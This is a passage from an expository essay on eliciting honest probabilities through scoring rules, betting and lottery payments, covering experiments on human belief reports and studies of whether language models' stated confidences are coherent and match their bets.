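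The size of the error depends on both the scoring rule and the influence. Oesterheld and colleagues bound it by the strength of the influence times the steepness of the rule's expected-score curve, divided by how sharply the curve bends. If the influence is limited, they can design rules for a yes-or-no event that make this bound as small as they like. They can't make it arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes.

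Another approach is to stop the forecaster from getting credit for its influence. One can repeatedly train it on the outcomes that followed its previous forecasts, treating those outcomes as fixed. If the forecasts eventually stop changing, the final one is honest, because it is the best forecast for the outcomes it produces. Oesterheld and colleagues show that prediction markets, in which traders bet on the outcome, can also produce honest or nearly honest forecasts. But honesty alone wouldn't protect the bank, because a forecast of 0.9 is also honest.

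*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) considers forecasts that help someone choose an action. The decision maker asks what would happen under each option, then takes the one with the most attractive forecast. Nobody can check the forecasts for the rejected options, so a forecaster can misreport them without a penalty. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that a decision maker can't rely on such forecasts to choose the best action. Yiling Chen and colleagues showed a year later that accurate forecasts are possible if the decision maker gives every action some chance of being chosen at random, but it will then sometimes take a bad action on purpose.

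*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes instead that several forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, where one's gain is another's loss. Making the outcome easier to predict then can't benefit them as a group.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

A cautious agent may buy a bet on A at any price up to 0.2, sell one at any price of 0.6 or more, and refuse to trade in between, so it has no betting quotient for A. Philosophers and statisticians often represent its opinion as a range of credences, here from 0.2 to 0.6, or more generally as a set of probability functions.

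The betting test adapts easily to ranges, but it splits into two requirements. The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book developed the standard theory, called them avoiding sure loss and coherence. An agent avoids sure loss if no combination of bets at its own buying and selling prices loses it money in every atom. For finitely many events, an agent meets this requirement exactly when at least one probability distribution falls within all its ranges. An agent that would pay up to 0.6 for a bet on A and up to 0.5 for a bet on not-A fails, because it would pay 1.1 for two bets that together always return 1.

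Coherence, in Walley's sense, also requires each range to take account of the others. Suppose the agent's range is 0.2 to 0.6 for A and 0.5 to 0.9 for not-A. It avoids sure loss, because probabilities of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for not-A fall within these ranges. But buying a bet on not-A for 0.5 has the same payoffs as selling a bet on A for 0.5, so the agent is committed to selling A at 0.5 even though it claims to be unwilling to sell below 0.6. Similarly, its willingness to buy A at 0.2 commits it to selling not-A at 0.8, below its stated price of 0.9. The coherent ranges are therefore 0.2 to 0.5 for A and 0.5 to 0.8 for not-A.

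The two requirements are equivalent when each event has a single price. The range then has zero width, so a distribution within it must match the price exactly, and an agent that avoids sure loss has no prices to correct.

The betting test is easy to pass with ranges. An agent that gives the range 0 to 1 for every event that could go either way avoids sure loss and is coherent, but reveals nothing about what it believes. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (2025), point out that an agent may have good reason to do this. If the opponent already knows whether an event A is true, they can make the agent lose at any buying price above 0 or selling price below 1, so only the range 0 to 1 is safe.

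Scoring rules have a more basic problem with ranges of probabilities. In 2012 Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved that no continuous scoring rule whose penalty is a single real number is strictly proper for such ranges. Suppose, for example, that an agent reports a range of 0.3 to 0.7 for A, and the rule averages the Brier penalties at the two ends. The penalty is 0.29 whether or not A occurs. A single forecast of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25 in both cases, so it dominates the range, and the agent has a reason to report 0.5 even if the range better represents its beliefs.

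Lowering the penalty for the range doesn't help. At 0.25, the range and the single forecast always have the same penalty, so the agent has no reason to prefer the honest report. At 0.24, an agent with a precise credence of 0.5 does better by pretending to have a range.

The same choice arises for any pair of penalties, because the penalties for single forecasts form an unbroken curve. A pair above the curve is worse than some single forecast whatever happens, and one on the curve gives the same penalties as a single forecast. A pair below the curve gives some agent with a precise credence an incentive to report a range.

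The theorem is a problem for the accuracy argument. Joyce has defended both an accuracy-based view of rationality and the use of sets of probability functions to model belief. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler generalise the impossibility theorem slightly and argue that these two views can't both be right. The betting argument doesn't conflict with ranges in this way, because an agent can refuse to trade at prices between its two limits.

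Scores can still reveal a set of credences if the agent doesn't have to summarise the set in one report. Schervish and colleagues suggest asking which single forecasts the agent finds acceptable under a strictly proper rule. The answer depends on how the agent makes decisions when its credences conflict. Suppose its set contains just two credences in A, 0.2 and 0.4:

- If it accepts a forecast that is best according to at least one of its credences, it accepts 0.2 and 0.4, which is exactly its set.
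- If it rejects a forecast only when some one alternative is better according to every credence in the set, it accepts everything from 0.2 to 0.4.
- If it minimises the worst expected penalty, it accepts only 0.4 under the Brier score.

In the third case, the answer also depends on the scoring rule. Under the Brier score, a report of 0.5 receives the same penalty whether or not A occurs, so an agent that guards against the worst case reports the value closest to 0.5 that its credences allow. Schervish and colleagues describe another strictly proper rule for which this neutral point is about 0.577. An agent whose credences range from 0.3 to 0.7 would therefore report 0.5 under the Brier score and about 0.577 under the other rule, and the person asking could not tell from either report that the agent has a range.

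Someone who wants to recover a set of credences must therefore know the agent's decision rule or agree on one with the agent. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) similarly argues that the person using a forecast should tell the forecaster how to weigh the conflicting possibilities, because the forecaster can't resolve its own indecision without giving up the uncertainty it is supposed to report.

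## How each method rewards a truthful report

An agent can pass a coherence test by reporting probabilities it doesn't hold, so to learn its actual credences we have to give it a reason to report them. The usual betting method, in which the agent names a price and an opponent picks a side, often doesn't give it one. Drawing the price at random fixes this, and the resulting bets are proper scoring rules in another form.

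### Guessing what the opponent thinks

Suppose an agent with credence 0.4 in rain must name a price for a bet that pays 1 if it rains, and its opponent then chooses whether the agent buys or sells at that price. Naming 0.4 is the safe choice for an agent that knows nothing about its opponent. But suppose the agent is sure that the opponent's credence is 0.7, and so that the opponent will buy at any price below 0.7. If the agent names 0.4, it sells the bet for what it thinks the bet is worth and expects no profit. If it names 0.65, it expects a profit of 0.25.

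The agent doesn't need to know the opponent's credence exactly. Let p be the agent's own credence, and let F(q) be the probability, in the agent's opinion, that the opponent's credence is below q. If the agent names q, the opponent sells with probability F(q) and buys otherwise, so the agent's expected profit is

(q − p)(1 − 2F(q))

The agent's expected profit is zero when its price q equals its credence p, and positive at every price between p and the opponent's median credence, the value that the opponent's credence is equally likely to be above or below. If the agent's credence is 0.4 and it thinks the opponent's could equally well be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, its best price is 0.55, with an expected profit of about 0.11. Reporting its true credence maximizes the agent's expected profit only if it thinks the opponent's credence is as likely to be above its own as below it.

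A coherence test may not detect this kind of misreport. Suppose the agent always names the midpoint between its own credence and the opponent's. If both sets of credences are coherent, so are the agent's prices, because the average of two probability distributions is also a probability distribution. Such guesses about the opponent led de Finetti to look beyond betting.

### A price that nobody chooses

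The agent no longer has a reason to misreport if a random draw sets the price. Suppose the agent reports a number q, and a computer then draws a price v uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The agent buys the bet at price v if v is below q, and otherwise there is no trade. The report affects whether the agent buys, but not the price it pays.

An agent with credence 0.4 wants to buy at every price below 0.4 and at no price above it, and only a report of 0.4 gives it exactly those trades.

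Let x be 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Each purchase has a payoff of x − v, so the agent's average payoff over all the possible prices is

∫₀^q (x − v) dv = qx − q²/2

Because x is either 0 or 1, x² equals x, and we can rewrite this as

x/2 − (x − q)²/2

The agent's report doesn't affect x/2, and the rest is minus half the Brier penalty. Maximizing the average payoff therefore means minimizing the Brier penalty. If the agent also sells the bet at every price above q, as a two-sided betting quotient would require, its average payoff is 1/2 minus the Brier penalty.

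The bets also show why the Brier score penalizes small misreports so lightly. If an agent with credence 0.4 reports 0.5, it makes a mistake only at prices between 0.4 and 0.5, which are a tenth of the possible prices. It overpays by 0.05 on average at those prices, so its expected loss is 0.005 in the version without selling.

Other proper scoring rules give some prices more weight than others. If w(v) is the weight on price v, the penalty for a report of q is

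- ∫_q^1 (1 − v) w(v) dv if the event occurs
- ∫₀^q v w(v) dv if it doesn't

Each formula compares the agent with someone who knew the outcome in advance. If the event occurs, the agent missed a profit by not buying at prices above q, and if it doesn't, the agent lost money by buying at prices below q. Schervish and colleagues take this form from Savage's 1971 paper on elicitation. Mark Schervish showed in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989) that, under mild technical conditions, every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event has this form.

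A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score, while a weight of 1/(v(1 − v)) at each price v gives the logarithmic rule. The logarithmic rule's weight is 4 at a price of 0.5, about 101 at 0.01 and about 1,001 at 0.001, which is why it penalizes confident errors so heavily. Its total weight over all prices is infinite, so no random draw of prices for a bet with a fixed stake can reproduce the rule.

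If all the weight is on a price of 0.5, the report affects the score only by being above or below 0.5, as in the earlier example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. A strictly proper rule needs some weight in every interval of prices, however short.

Economists developed the idea of a random price separately. In 1964 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak described a way to find the lowest price at which someone would sell a gamble. The owner states a price, and the experimenter draws an offer at random. The owner sells at the offered price if it is at least as high as the stated price, and otherwise keeps the gamble. An owner who overstates the price may miss an offer they would have liked to accept, and one who understates it may have to sell for less than the gamble is worth to them. Economists now also use this Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism to elicit probabilities.

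### Agents that dislike risk

These calculations assume that the agent wants the highest average payment. Many people are risk-averse and would rather have 50 dollars for certain than an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. Economists represent this preference with a utility function that rises more slowly as the payment grows, such as the square root.

Suppose an experimenter pays an agent 1 minus its Brier penalty, and the agent's utility is the square root of the payment. The agent has credence 0.8 in an event. If it reports 0.8, it gets 0.96 if the event occurs and 0.36 if it doesn't. But its expected utility is highest if it reports about 0.74, which gets it about 0.93 if the event occurs and 0.45 if it doesn't. This report lowers the expected payment only from 0.840 to 0.836, and the agent gets more if the event doesn't occur.

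The same preference affects betting prices. If this agent starts with savings of 1, it will pay at most about 0.74 for a bet that pays 1 if the event occurs, and it will sell that bet for no less than about 0.83. It therefore has no single price at which it would take either side.

Risk aversion can even make a coherent agent look incoherent. Suppose exactly one of three events will occur, and the agent has a credence of 1/3 in each. It reports a probability for each event, and the experimenter pays it for one report chosen at random. With the square-root utility function, its best report is about 0.37 for each event, and the three reports add up to 1.12. Anyone who treated these reports as credences would wrongly conclude that the agent's credences break the addition axiom.

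One remedy is to correct the reports afterwards. In *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) estimated how people distort their reports when the probabilities are known, then used the estimates to correct reports about events with unknown probabilities. The correction brought the total for an event and its alternatives closer to 100%, but some discrepancy remained.

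Lowering the stakes is another option, because a smooth utility function is nearly linear over a small range of payments. But this also shrinks the reward for honesty, which was already small.

### Payment in lottery tickets

An experimenter can also avoid the problem by paying with chances to win a single prize. The score then determines the probability of winning. The version that Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui published in 2013, called the binarized scoring rule, gives the agent a chance of 1 − (1 − q)² if the event occurs and 1 − q² if it doesn't. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, calculate these chances for several reports. The last column here applies to an agent with credence 0.8:

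| Report | Chance of winning if the event occurs | Chance if it doesn't | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The agent can only win the prize or win nothing. As long as it prefers the prize, its expected utility rises linearly with its overall chance of winning, whatever its attitude to risk. It should therefore report 0.8.

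An experimenter can run this lottery without mentioning squares. A computer draws two random numbers between 0 and 1. If the event occurs, the agent wins if its report, q, is above the smaller number. If the event doesn't occur, the agent wins if q is below the larger number. The chance that both numbers exceed q is (1 − q)², and the chance that both fall below q is q², so these rules give the probabilities in the table.

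The method works only if agents combine the two chances correctly and care only about the overall chance of winning. Reinhard Selten, Abdolkarim Sadrieh and Klaus Abbink tested whether lottery payment makes people behave as if they were indifferent to risk. They found that it did worse than paying money, which also failed (*Money Does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior, but Binary Lotteries Do even Worse*, 1999).

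### When the prize is worth more in some outcomes

Lottery tickets don't help if the value of the prize depends on the event itself. Someone with no heirs may think they could die this year and still refuse to pay anything for a bet that pays 1,000 dollars if they do, because they would have no use for the money.

In a less extreme case, suppose a bettor knows that a euro will be worth 1 dollar if A occurs and 1.20 dollars if it doesn't. If the bettor's betting quotient for A is 1/2 in dollars, it is 5/11 in euros. At that price, the buyer of a 1-euro bet gains 6/11 of a euro if A occurs, worth 6/11 of a dollar, and loses 5/11 of a euro if it doesn't, also worth 6/11 of a dollar. Because the gain and loss are equal in dollars, someone who considers an even bet in dollars fair will consider this bet equally fair.

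The bettor is coherent in both currencies, because the quotients for A and not-A add up to 1 in each (1/2 and 1/2 in dollars, 5/11 and 6/11 in euros). An opponent can't make a Dutch book by mixing currencies either, because every bet has an expected value of zero if we convert it to dollars and give A a probability of 1/2.

So is the bettor's credence 1/2 or 5/11? If a dollar is worth the same to the bettor whether or not A occurs, it is 1/2. If a euro is, it is 5/11. In general, if the bettor has credence p and the currency is worth a to them when A occurs and b when it doesn't, their quotient r satisfies

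r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × a/b

The price gives only the product on the right. A quotient of 1/2 in dollars would also fit a credence of 2/3 if a dollar were worth half as much to the bettor when A occurs as when it doesn't. Smaller stakes don't help, because the ratio a/b is the same for a cent as for a dollar.

Scoring rules have the same problem. The bettor's best report is 5/11 if an experimenter charges a Brier penalty in euros, and 1/2 if the penalty is in dollars. Paying with chances to win a prize in euros also leads to a report of 5/11. Neither method can separate the credence from the value of the payment without a further assumption about what the agent wants.

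This difficulty also arises with real participants. In *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, Benoit, Dubra and Romagnoli used matching probabilities to study people's beliefs about their own performance. A matching probability is the chance of winning at which a person finds a random lottery as good as a bet on the event. Participants liked betting on doing well and disliked betting on doing badly, regardless of the money involved, so they reported probabilities of success 18% higher than their actual beliefs.

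Experimenters usually assume at least that people want more money. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that any specific assumption about what a language model wants is hard to justify, and that it is difficult to offer a model an incentive it has reason to take seriously. They instead test a model's stated probabilities against its decisions, without assuming what the model values.

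### Does payment improve people's reports?

Even with people, payment has had mixed results. In *Belief elicitation*, Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015) had participants play a simple two-player game and state how likely the other player was to act in various ways. The study compared introspection, in which people state their beliefs and earn nothing for accuracy, with five methods that reward truthful reports. It tested whether the reports satisfied the addition axiom, matched what the other players did, and predicted the participant's own choices in the game.

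Paying for truthful reports made them better predictors of the participants' own choices, but not more accurate or more additive. The working-paper version of *Belief elicitation* also found no differences among the five paid methods. Correcting for risk aversion made the reports from scoring rules more additive, as the square-root example would suggest.

The predictions may be better because payment brings out the beliefs people act on, or because people thinking about a payment try harder to make their stated beliefs agree with their choices. We can't tell from the comparison which explanation is right, since nobody can observe the beliefs directly.

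Danz and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about probabilities that the participants already knew. They recruited about 60 University of Pittsburgh students for each version of the experiment. In each of ten rounds, a student learned the chance that a computer would select a red urn instead of a blue one, such as 8 in 10. The student then reported how likely the red urn was, and the binarized scoring rule determined the chance of winning $8. Students had the best chance of winning if they repeated the number on the screen.

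The instructions told every student that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning, but the groups received different amounts of detail. One group saw the chances of winning for each report they considered. Another saw the same chances and also had a calculator that combined them into an overall chance. A third read a short description of the procedure with two random numbers, and a fourth got no details about the payment rule. The table shows how often each group reported something other than the known probability:

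| Information about the payment | All reports | Known probability 0.5 | Other known probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| Chances and calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| Description only | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| No details | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |

Half of the students who got no details reported truthfully in all ten rounds, compared with 15% of those who saw the chances of winning. When students who saw the chances misreported a probability other than 0.5, 54% of the false reports fell between the true probability and 0.5, and 33% were too extreme. Another group began without details but learned after each round what chance of winning their report had given them. Their share of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

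The table of winning chances may explain why students shifted their reports towards 50%. A student who knows that the probability is 0.8 can report 0.7 and raise the chance of winning if the less likely urn is selected from 36% to 51%, while lowering the overall chance by only one percentage point. Some students went further and reported 50%, because it guaranteed a 75% chance of winning whichever urn the computer selected. One of them explained this choice as risk aversion, but across the whole group, attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported.

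The calculator should have helped students who couldn't combine the two chances. For probabilities other than 0.5, Danz and colleagues attribute about 25% of the false reports to this difficulty, because the calculator removed about that share. They attribute 38% to confusion about the task or other causes unrelated to the incentives, since students who weren't given details of the incentives also made mistakes. They attribute the remaining 37% to some other effect of the incentives, such as a wish to hedge. These estimates are rough because they come from comparing different groups of students.

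In a separate test, Danz and colleagues didn't ask about beliefs. They asked 162 people to choose one of 11 pairs of lottery tickets, each with one red and one blue ticket, that had the same chances of winning as under the scoring rule. Participants knew the probability that the red ticket would be the one that counted. Most didn't choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning. When the red ticket had a 20% chance of counting, about half chose a pair whose two chances of winning were too close together, which is equivalent to reporting a probability too near 0.5.

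Such distortions can change a study's conclusions by hiding the difference it was designed to measure. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, in which participants stated how likely they were to come first in a group of four at an adding task. Among participants who didn't see the chances of winning the prize, men's reports were about 15 percentage points higher than those of women who had performed equally well. Among those who did, this gap in confidence was about 4 points and not statistically significant.

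Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalysed the data from the original experiments in a replication report and confirmed the bias towards the centre, which supports the original analysis but isn't independent evidence. Other payment methods seem to have similar effects. In a further experiment by Danz and colleagues, which paid participants by a Brier-type score, giving them details about the incentives raised the rate of false reports from 25.6% to 39.2% for probabilities other than 0.5. Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, found that revealing the incentives of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism also increased false reports, and attributed this to misunderstanding. Participants spent the same time on the task whether or not they knew the incentives.

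This doesn't show that unpaid reports are better, because the students who got no details could still win 8 dollars, and the experimenters had told them that accuracy gave them the best chance. Telling them this worked better than showing them the numbers behind it, but it works only if participants trust the experimenter.

Danz and colleagues suggest asking simpler questions when a study doesn't need an exact credence. If a theory predicts that people will act differently once their credence passes 0.3, the experimenter can ask whether it is above 0.3. This is equivalent to a random-price method in which the price is always 0.3. A person with credence 0.8 who refuses to buy a bet at that price gives up an expected profit of 0.5, so the incentive is much stronger than the one-point penalty for reporting 0.7 under the lottery rule. But credences of 0.4 and 0.9 produce the same answer.

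## Whether a stated probability is a belief the model would bet on

The payment methods tried on people assume that each participant has a credence to report. A language model may not have one. It may write "75%" because it has a credence of 0.75, or only because people often write "75%" in reply to such questions.

Keeling and Street begin by asking what researchers mean when they call a model 75% confident, and they reject two readings that don't credit the model with a mental state. The first reading treats the claim as shorthand for a token probability, but researchers attribute confidence in claims about films and logic, not only about which token comes next. The second treats the number as just a useful signal, tuned to be calibrated. But many of these researchers say they want honest models, and they worry that a model could become calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. That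 worry makes sense only if the model has a confidence of its own that the imitation might not match.

Keeling and Street take the researchers to mean by "credence" the same kind of mental state that people have. Many economists would instead mean a number that summarises an agent's choices. On that reading, a model's bets would be the main evidence of its credences, whereas bets and stated probabilities are both indirect evidence of a mental state.

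The evidence that models have credences is mixed. Their own reports are weak evidence, because they learned to write from people who have credences. A better argument is that credences would explain some of their abilities, such as navigating a simulated environment through text commands and then describing it. But a model might also do this by following statistical patterns in language. Probes, which are small separate networks trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a sentence is true, do better than chance. Keeling and Street point out that this shows only that the activity carries information about truth. The model's desires would also carry this information if the model tended to want true things to be true.

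### From tokens to a credence

Even if models have credences, the usual techniques may not measure them. A single stated probability is weak evidence, because the model may give a different number when asked again. Asking a hundred times helps, but the spread of answers depends on sampling settings the researcher chooses.

One of these is the temperature. At a temperature of T, each token's probability is proportional to its probability at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/T. Suppose a model has two possible one-word answers:

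| Temperature | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

The model is the same in every row, so at most one row can show its credence. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, which is typically used in training, and sampling from all tokens instead of discarding unlikely ones. This removes the distortion, but they know of no mechanism that would make the share of each answer match a credence.

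Token probabilities are also hard to convert into credences, because they are assigned to words rather than claims. The probability of "Yes" alone understates the model's credence, since the model could also agree by writing "sure" or "absolutely". A researcher can add the probabilities of these words and rescale the total to exclude irrelevant tokens such as "triangle". But "probably" and "unsure" are relevant. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.70 and "probably" has 0.12, it is unclear how to combine them, since "probably" already expresses a degree of confidence. The probabilities also change when the researcher rewords the question, and Keeling and Street see no principled way to choose one wording over another.

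### Must a next-word predictor be incoherent?

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein goes beyond these doubts and argues that the way models choose their words prevents their answers from being coherent.

His main example has two events, A and B, that can't both occur. The model is uncertain between three hypotheses about how likely they are:

| Hypothesis | Weight | A | B | A or B |
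|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| P2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| P3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each hypothesis is coherent. When someone asks how likely A is, the model's probability of writing "30%" is 0.4, the weight of P1. If the model always writes its most likely answer, it gives 30% for A and 40% for B, the values under P1. But it gives 30% for "A or B", because that is the value under both P2 and P3, which have a combined weight of 0.6.

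Goldstein turns these answers into a Dutch book with a prompt about an imaginary casino, in which the model names prices for bets that pay 100 dollars. The model buys the bet on A for 30 dollars and the bet on B for 40, and sells the bet on "A or B" for 30, so it loses 40 dollars whatever happens.

A person with the same uncertainty could average the three hypotheses by weight, which gives 21% for A, 25% for B and their sum, 46%, for "A or B". The model's answers don't add up this way because it picks the most likely reply to each question separately. Drawing replies at random doesn't fix this, since three independent draws would be coherent only about 17% of the time in this example.

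The argument assumes, among other things, that the model's token probabilities fit the meaning of the questions, so that its answers about "A or B" reflect the same hypotheses as its answers about A. A model without this property could still write coherent answers. For example, if it is more likely to write "no" than "yes" when asked about A and about B, it could put all its probability on "no" for "A or B". Goldstein replies that such a model would predict human text less accurately, since people who accept A usually accept "A or B" too. But lower accuracy wouldn't prevent the model from giving coherent answers.

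Another premise is that the model is uncertain enough. If P1 had a weight of 0.6, a model that always wrote its most likely answer would follow P1 every time and be coherent. Goldstein argues that training discourages models from putting all their probability on one answer. But a weight of 0.6 is far from certainty, so his reply works best for models that draw their answers at random. He also assumes that the main pressure on the model is to predict varied human text. He sets aside later stages of training as irrelevant, but a developer could use them to reward consistent probabilities.

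Even if we grant both premises, a researcher can still get a coherent set of numbers. One who can see the token probabilities can use them to weight the percentages and take the average, as the person did, and one who can't see them can ask each question many times and average the replies. Either method gives 21%, 25% and 46%, apart from sampling error. So the example shows that a single written answer is a bad summary of the model's token probabilities.

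Goldstein thinks the incoherence also makes it harder to credit models with beliefs. Many philosophers hold that a system has beliefs and desires if they are the best explanation of its behaviour. People are incoherent too, but we can often explain this as beliefs and desires plus noise or a particular bias. Goldstein says we already have a better explanation for a model's behaviour, that it follows its token probabilities. This argument is not decisive, since neurons also explain what people do without ruling out an explanation by beliefs.

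### One agent or several?

Goldstein's argument also assumes that each question comes in a new session. In a single conversation, the model's earlier answers of 30% for A and 40% for B are in its context, so it can calculate that "A or B" should be 70%. He therefore suggests that the agent may be the conversation rather than the underlying model.

The order of the questions matters if the model's later answers have to fit its earlier ones. If the researcher asks about "A or B" first, the answer is 30%. This leaves only P2 and P3, so the later answers for A and B will be 10% and 20% in some order. Both conversations are coherent, but the probability given for "A or B" is 70% in one and 30% in the other, so neither number is the model's credence in any lasting sense.

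Andrews's proposal to test coherence only within an assigned role is based on a similar idea. Matta and colleagues disagree, arguing that the probabilities given in response to separate prompts are still estimates about the same world. If someone gives a probability of rain in one conversation and a higher probability of rain and cold in another, they are still incoherent.

This is right about a person, who has one set of beliefs in both conversations. But the model's answers could come from different believers even though the questions concern the same world. Christensen's husband and wife also have credences about the same world, and their disagreement doesn't make either of them irrational.

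Matta and colleagues collected a model's stated confidences in rival answers, and their total differed from 1 by about 5 on average. How we interpret this result depends on whether we treat the model or each conversation as the agent, because the model rated each answer in the conversation where it had just given that answer. It might state near-certainty in Fincher in a conversation where it had answered "Fincher", and near-certainty in Coppola in another. These confidences are wildly incoherent if they belong to one agent, but if each conversation is its own agent, the agents are overconfident and disagree with each other.

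We need to decide how many agents are involved only if we want to call the model irrational, and many practical uses don't require that. A hospital that gets 0.9 for one diagnosis in one session and 0.8 for an incompatible diagnosis in another can't rely on both numbers, whether one agent or several produced them. Matta and colleagues have such practical uses in mind, including deciding when a model should decline to answer or pass a question to a stronger model.

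Some models are incoherent even within one conversation. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, tested this with 767 patient records from a diabetes study. They showed seven models some of a patient's measurements, read the probability of diabetes from the models' token probabilities, and then revealed the remaining measurements and asked again. They also asked how likely the new measurements would be if the patient had diabetes and if not. Bayes' theorem, which follows from the product rule, uses these two likelihoods and the first probability to calculate what the second should be:

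p₂ = L₁p₁ / (L₁p₁ + L₀(1 − p₁))

Here p₁ is the first probability, and L₁ and L₀ are the likelihoods with and without diabetes. The average squared gap between the calculated and reported values was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others, which means typical gaps ranged from about 24 to 50 percentage points across the models. The likelihoods may account for some of the gap, since it is hard to estimate how probable a particular set of measurements is. But for every model except GPT-4o, the second probability predicted the diagnosis worse than the first, even though the model had more information when it gave the second.

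### The verdict depends on the measure

In Matta and colleagues' main results, how consistent a model's confidence appears depends heavily on how researchers measure it. They used 1,500 two-step questions from the MuSiQue dataset. By the product rule, a model's confidence in its answer to the full question should equal its confidence in the first step multiplied by its confidence in the second step given the first. Stated confidence missed this by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.27 for the "True" token and 0.26 for sample shares. Stated confidence also changed by only 0.025 when the researchers reworded a question.

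Stated confidence did well because it was nearly always close to 1. A model that reports 1 for everything satisfies the product rule, since 1 × 1 = 1, and its reports stay the same when someone rewords the question. But such reports barely help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Matta and colleagues calculated the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer would get a higher number than a randomly chosen incorrect one. It was 56% for stated confidence, 60% for the "True" token and 83% for sample shares, compared with 50% for guessing.

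Sample shares are more informative, but using them to measure the model's credences still assumes that the two match. The researchers drew their samples at a temperature of 0.5, rather than the temperature of 1 that Keeling and Street recommend. A lower temperature usually exaggerates a model's preference for its most likely answer, although the effect is hard to predict when the model writes out long reasoning first.

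A model could also have coherent credences and still lose confidence when the researchers supply the first step, as happened on 31% of questions. Supplying that step makes the question easier only if the model already had it right. Suppose a model has credence 0.9 in the false claim that Quentin Tarantino directed *Fight Club* and is certain that he was born in 1963. It should have a confidence of at least 0.9 in "1963" as the director's birth year. If the researchers then tell it that David Fincher directed the film, and it is unsure when he was born, its confidence in its answer might fall to 0.5 even though its credences are coherent.

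Chance could also produce many of the falls. If the model is certain of the first step, its confidence should be the same for both questions. Suppose it would give its most likely answer to each question 80% of the time. With sixteen samples per question, that answer's share would still be lower on the second question than on the first about 41% of the time. Matta and colleagues argue that their violations are not just noise, because the effect of rewording a question grew by 16% when they raised the number of samples from four to sixteen. This is good evidence about rewording, but it doesn't show how many of the falls on two-step questions were due to chance. In smaller runs on five other models, the share of falls ranged from 14% to 40%, with standard errors of 7 to 9 percentage points.

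The choice of confidence measure can even reverse the conclusion about whether a model acts on its confidence. In another of Pal and colleagues' experiments, the researchers challenged a model's answers, for example by saying they were incorrect. A model that acts on its confidence should keep its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones. The researchers sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated the rank correlation between confidence and the share of answers that the model kept. A correlation of 1 means that the model always kept a larger share of answers in more confident groups, and −1 means that it always kept a smaller share. On short factual questions, the correlation for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.64 when they measured confidence by sample shares and −0.89 when they used token probabilities.

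### Bets that contradict stated probabilities

Pal and colleagues also compared models' stated probabilities with their bets. They used 366 yes-or-no questions about future events from Metaculus, a website where people submit forecasts. All the questions opened after the models' training data ended, and each had at least 100 forecasters. The researchers first got each model's probability, both by asking for it and by reading token probabilities. They then told the model it had 100 dollars, presented the Metaculus forecast as a market price, and asked it to place a bet.

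The prompt also specified what the model should want. In one version it was to maximise its expected money. A model with a probability above the market price should then bet all 100 dollars on "yes", and one with a probability below it should bet everything on "no". In the other version, the model was to maximise the expected logarithm of its money. If its probability is p and the market price is m, with p above m, it should bet this fraction of its money on "yes":

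(p − m) / (1 − m)

For example, with a probability of 0.55 and a price of 0.45, it should bet about 18 dollars.

No model bet more than 79% of the time on the side its probability favoured, under any combination of instructions and measure. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini bet on the wrong side more often than not. With the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the best bets for their own probabilities than not betting would have been.

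The models could mostly do the arithmetic. When the event was a fair coin toss and the market price was 0.25 or 0.75, every model except Gemma 2 9B always chose the right side, and GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash also bet exactly the right amount. Random variation doesn't explain the results well either. The models' choices of side under the two goals correlated at about 0.85 to 0.90, so their bets were fairly consistent with each other, even though they didn't match the models' stated probabilities.

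This doesn't yet show that the models bet against their beliefs, because they may have bet sensibly on a new estimate. The betting prompt showed the market price and told the model to form its own estimate, without repeating the model's earlier probability. Seeing the price could reasonably move the estimate towards it. That would make the bet smaller, but it wouldn't move the bet to the other side unless the estimate went past the price. Researchers could test this by recording the estimate the model makes while betting and comparing it with the bet and the earlier probability.

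The prompt's wording may also have contributed. In the only worked example in the betting prompt that Pal and colleagues print, the trader bets on "yes". A model that copied the example would often bet on "yes" whatever it believed. The printed coin-toss prompt had an example for each side, so success on that task doesn't rule out this explanation.

The seven models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Pal and colleagues also report that better-calibrated models tended to bet less in line with their token probabilities, with rank correlations of −0.46 and −0.25 under the two goals. With only seven models, correlations of this size could easily be due to chance.

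### Decisions without assumed preferences

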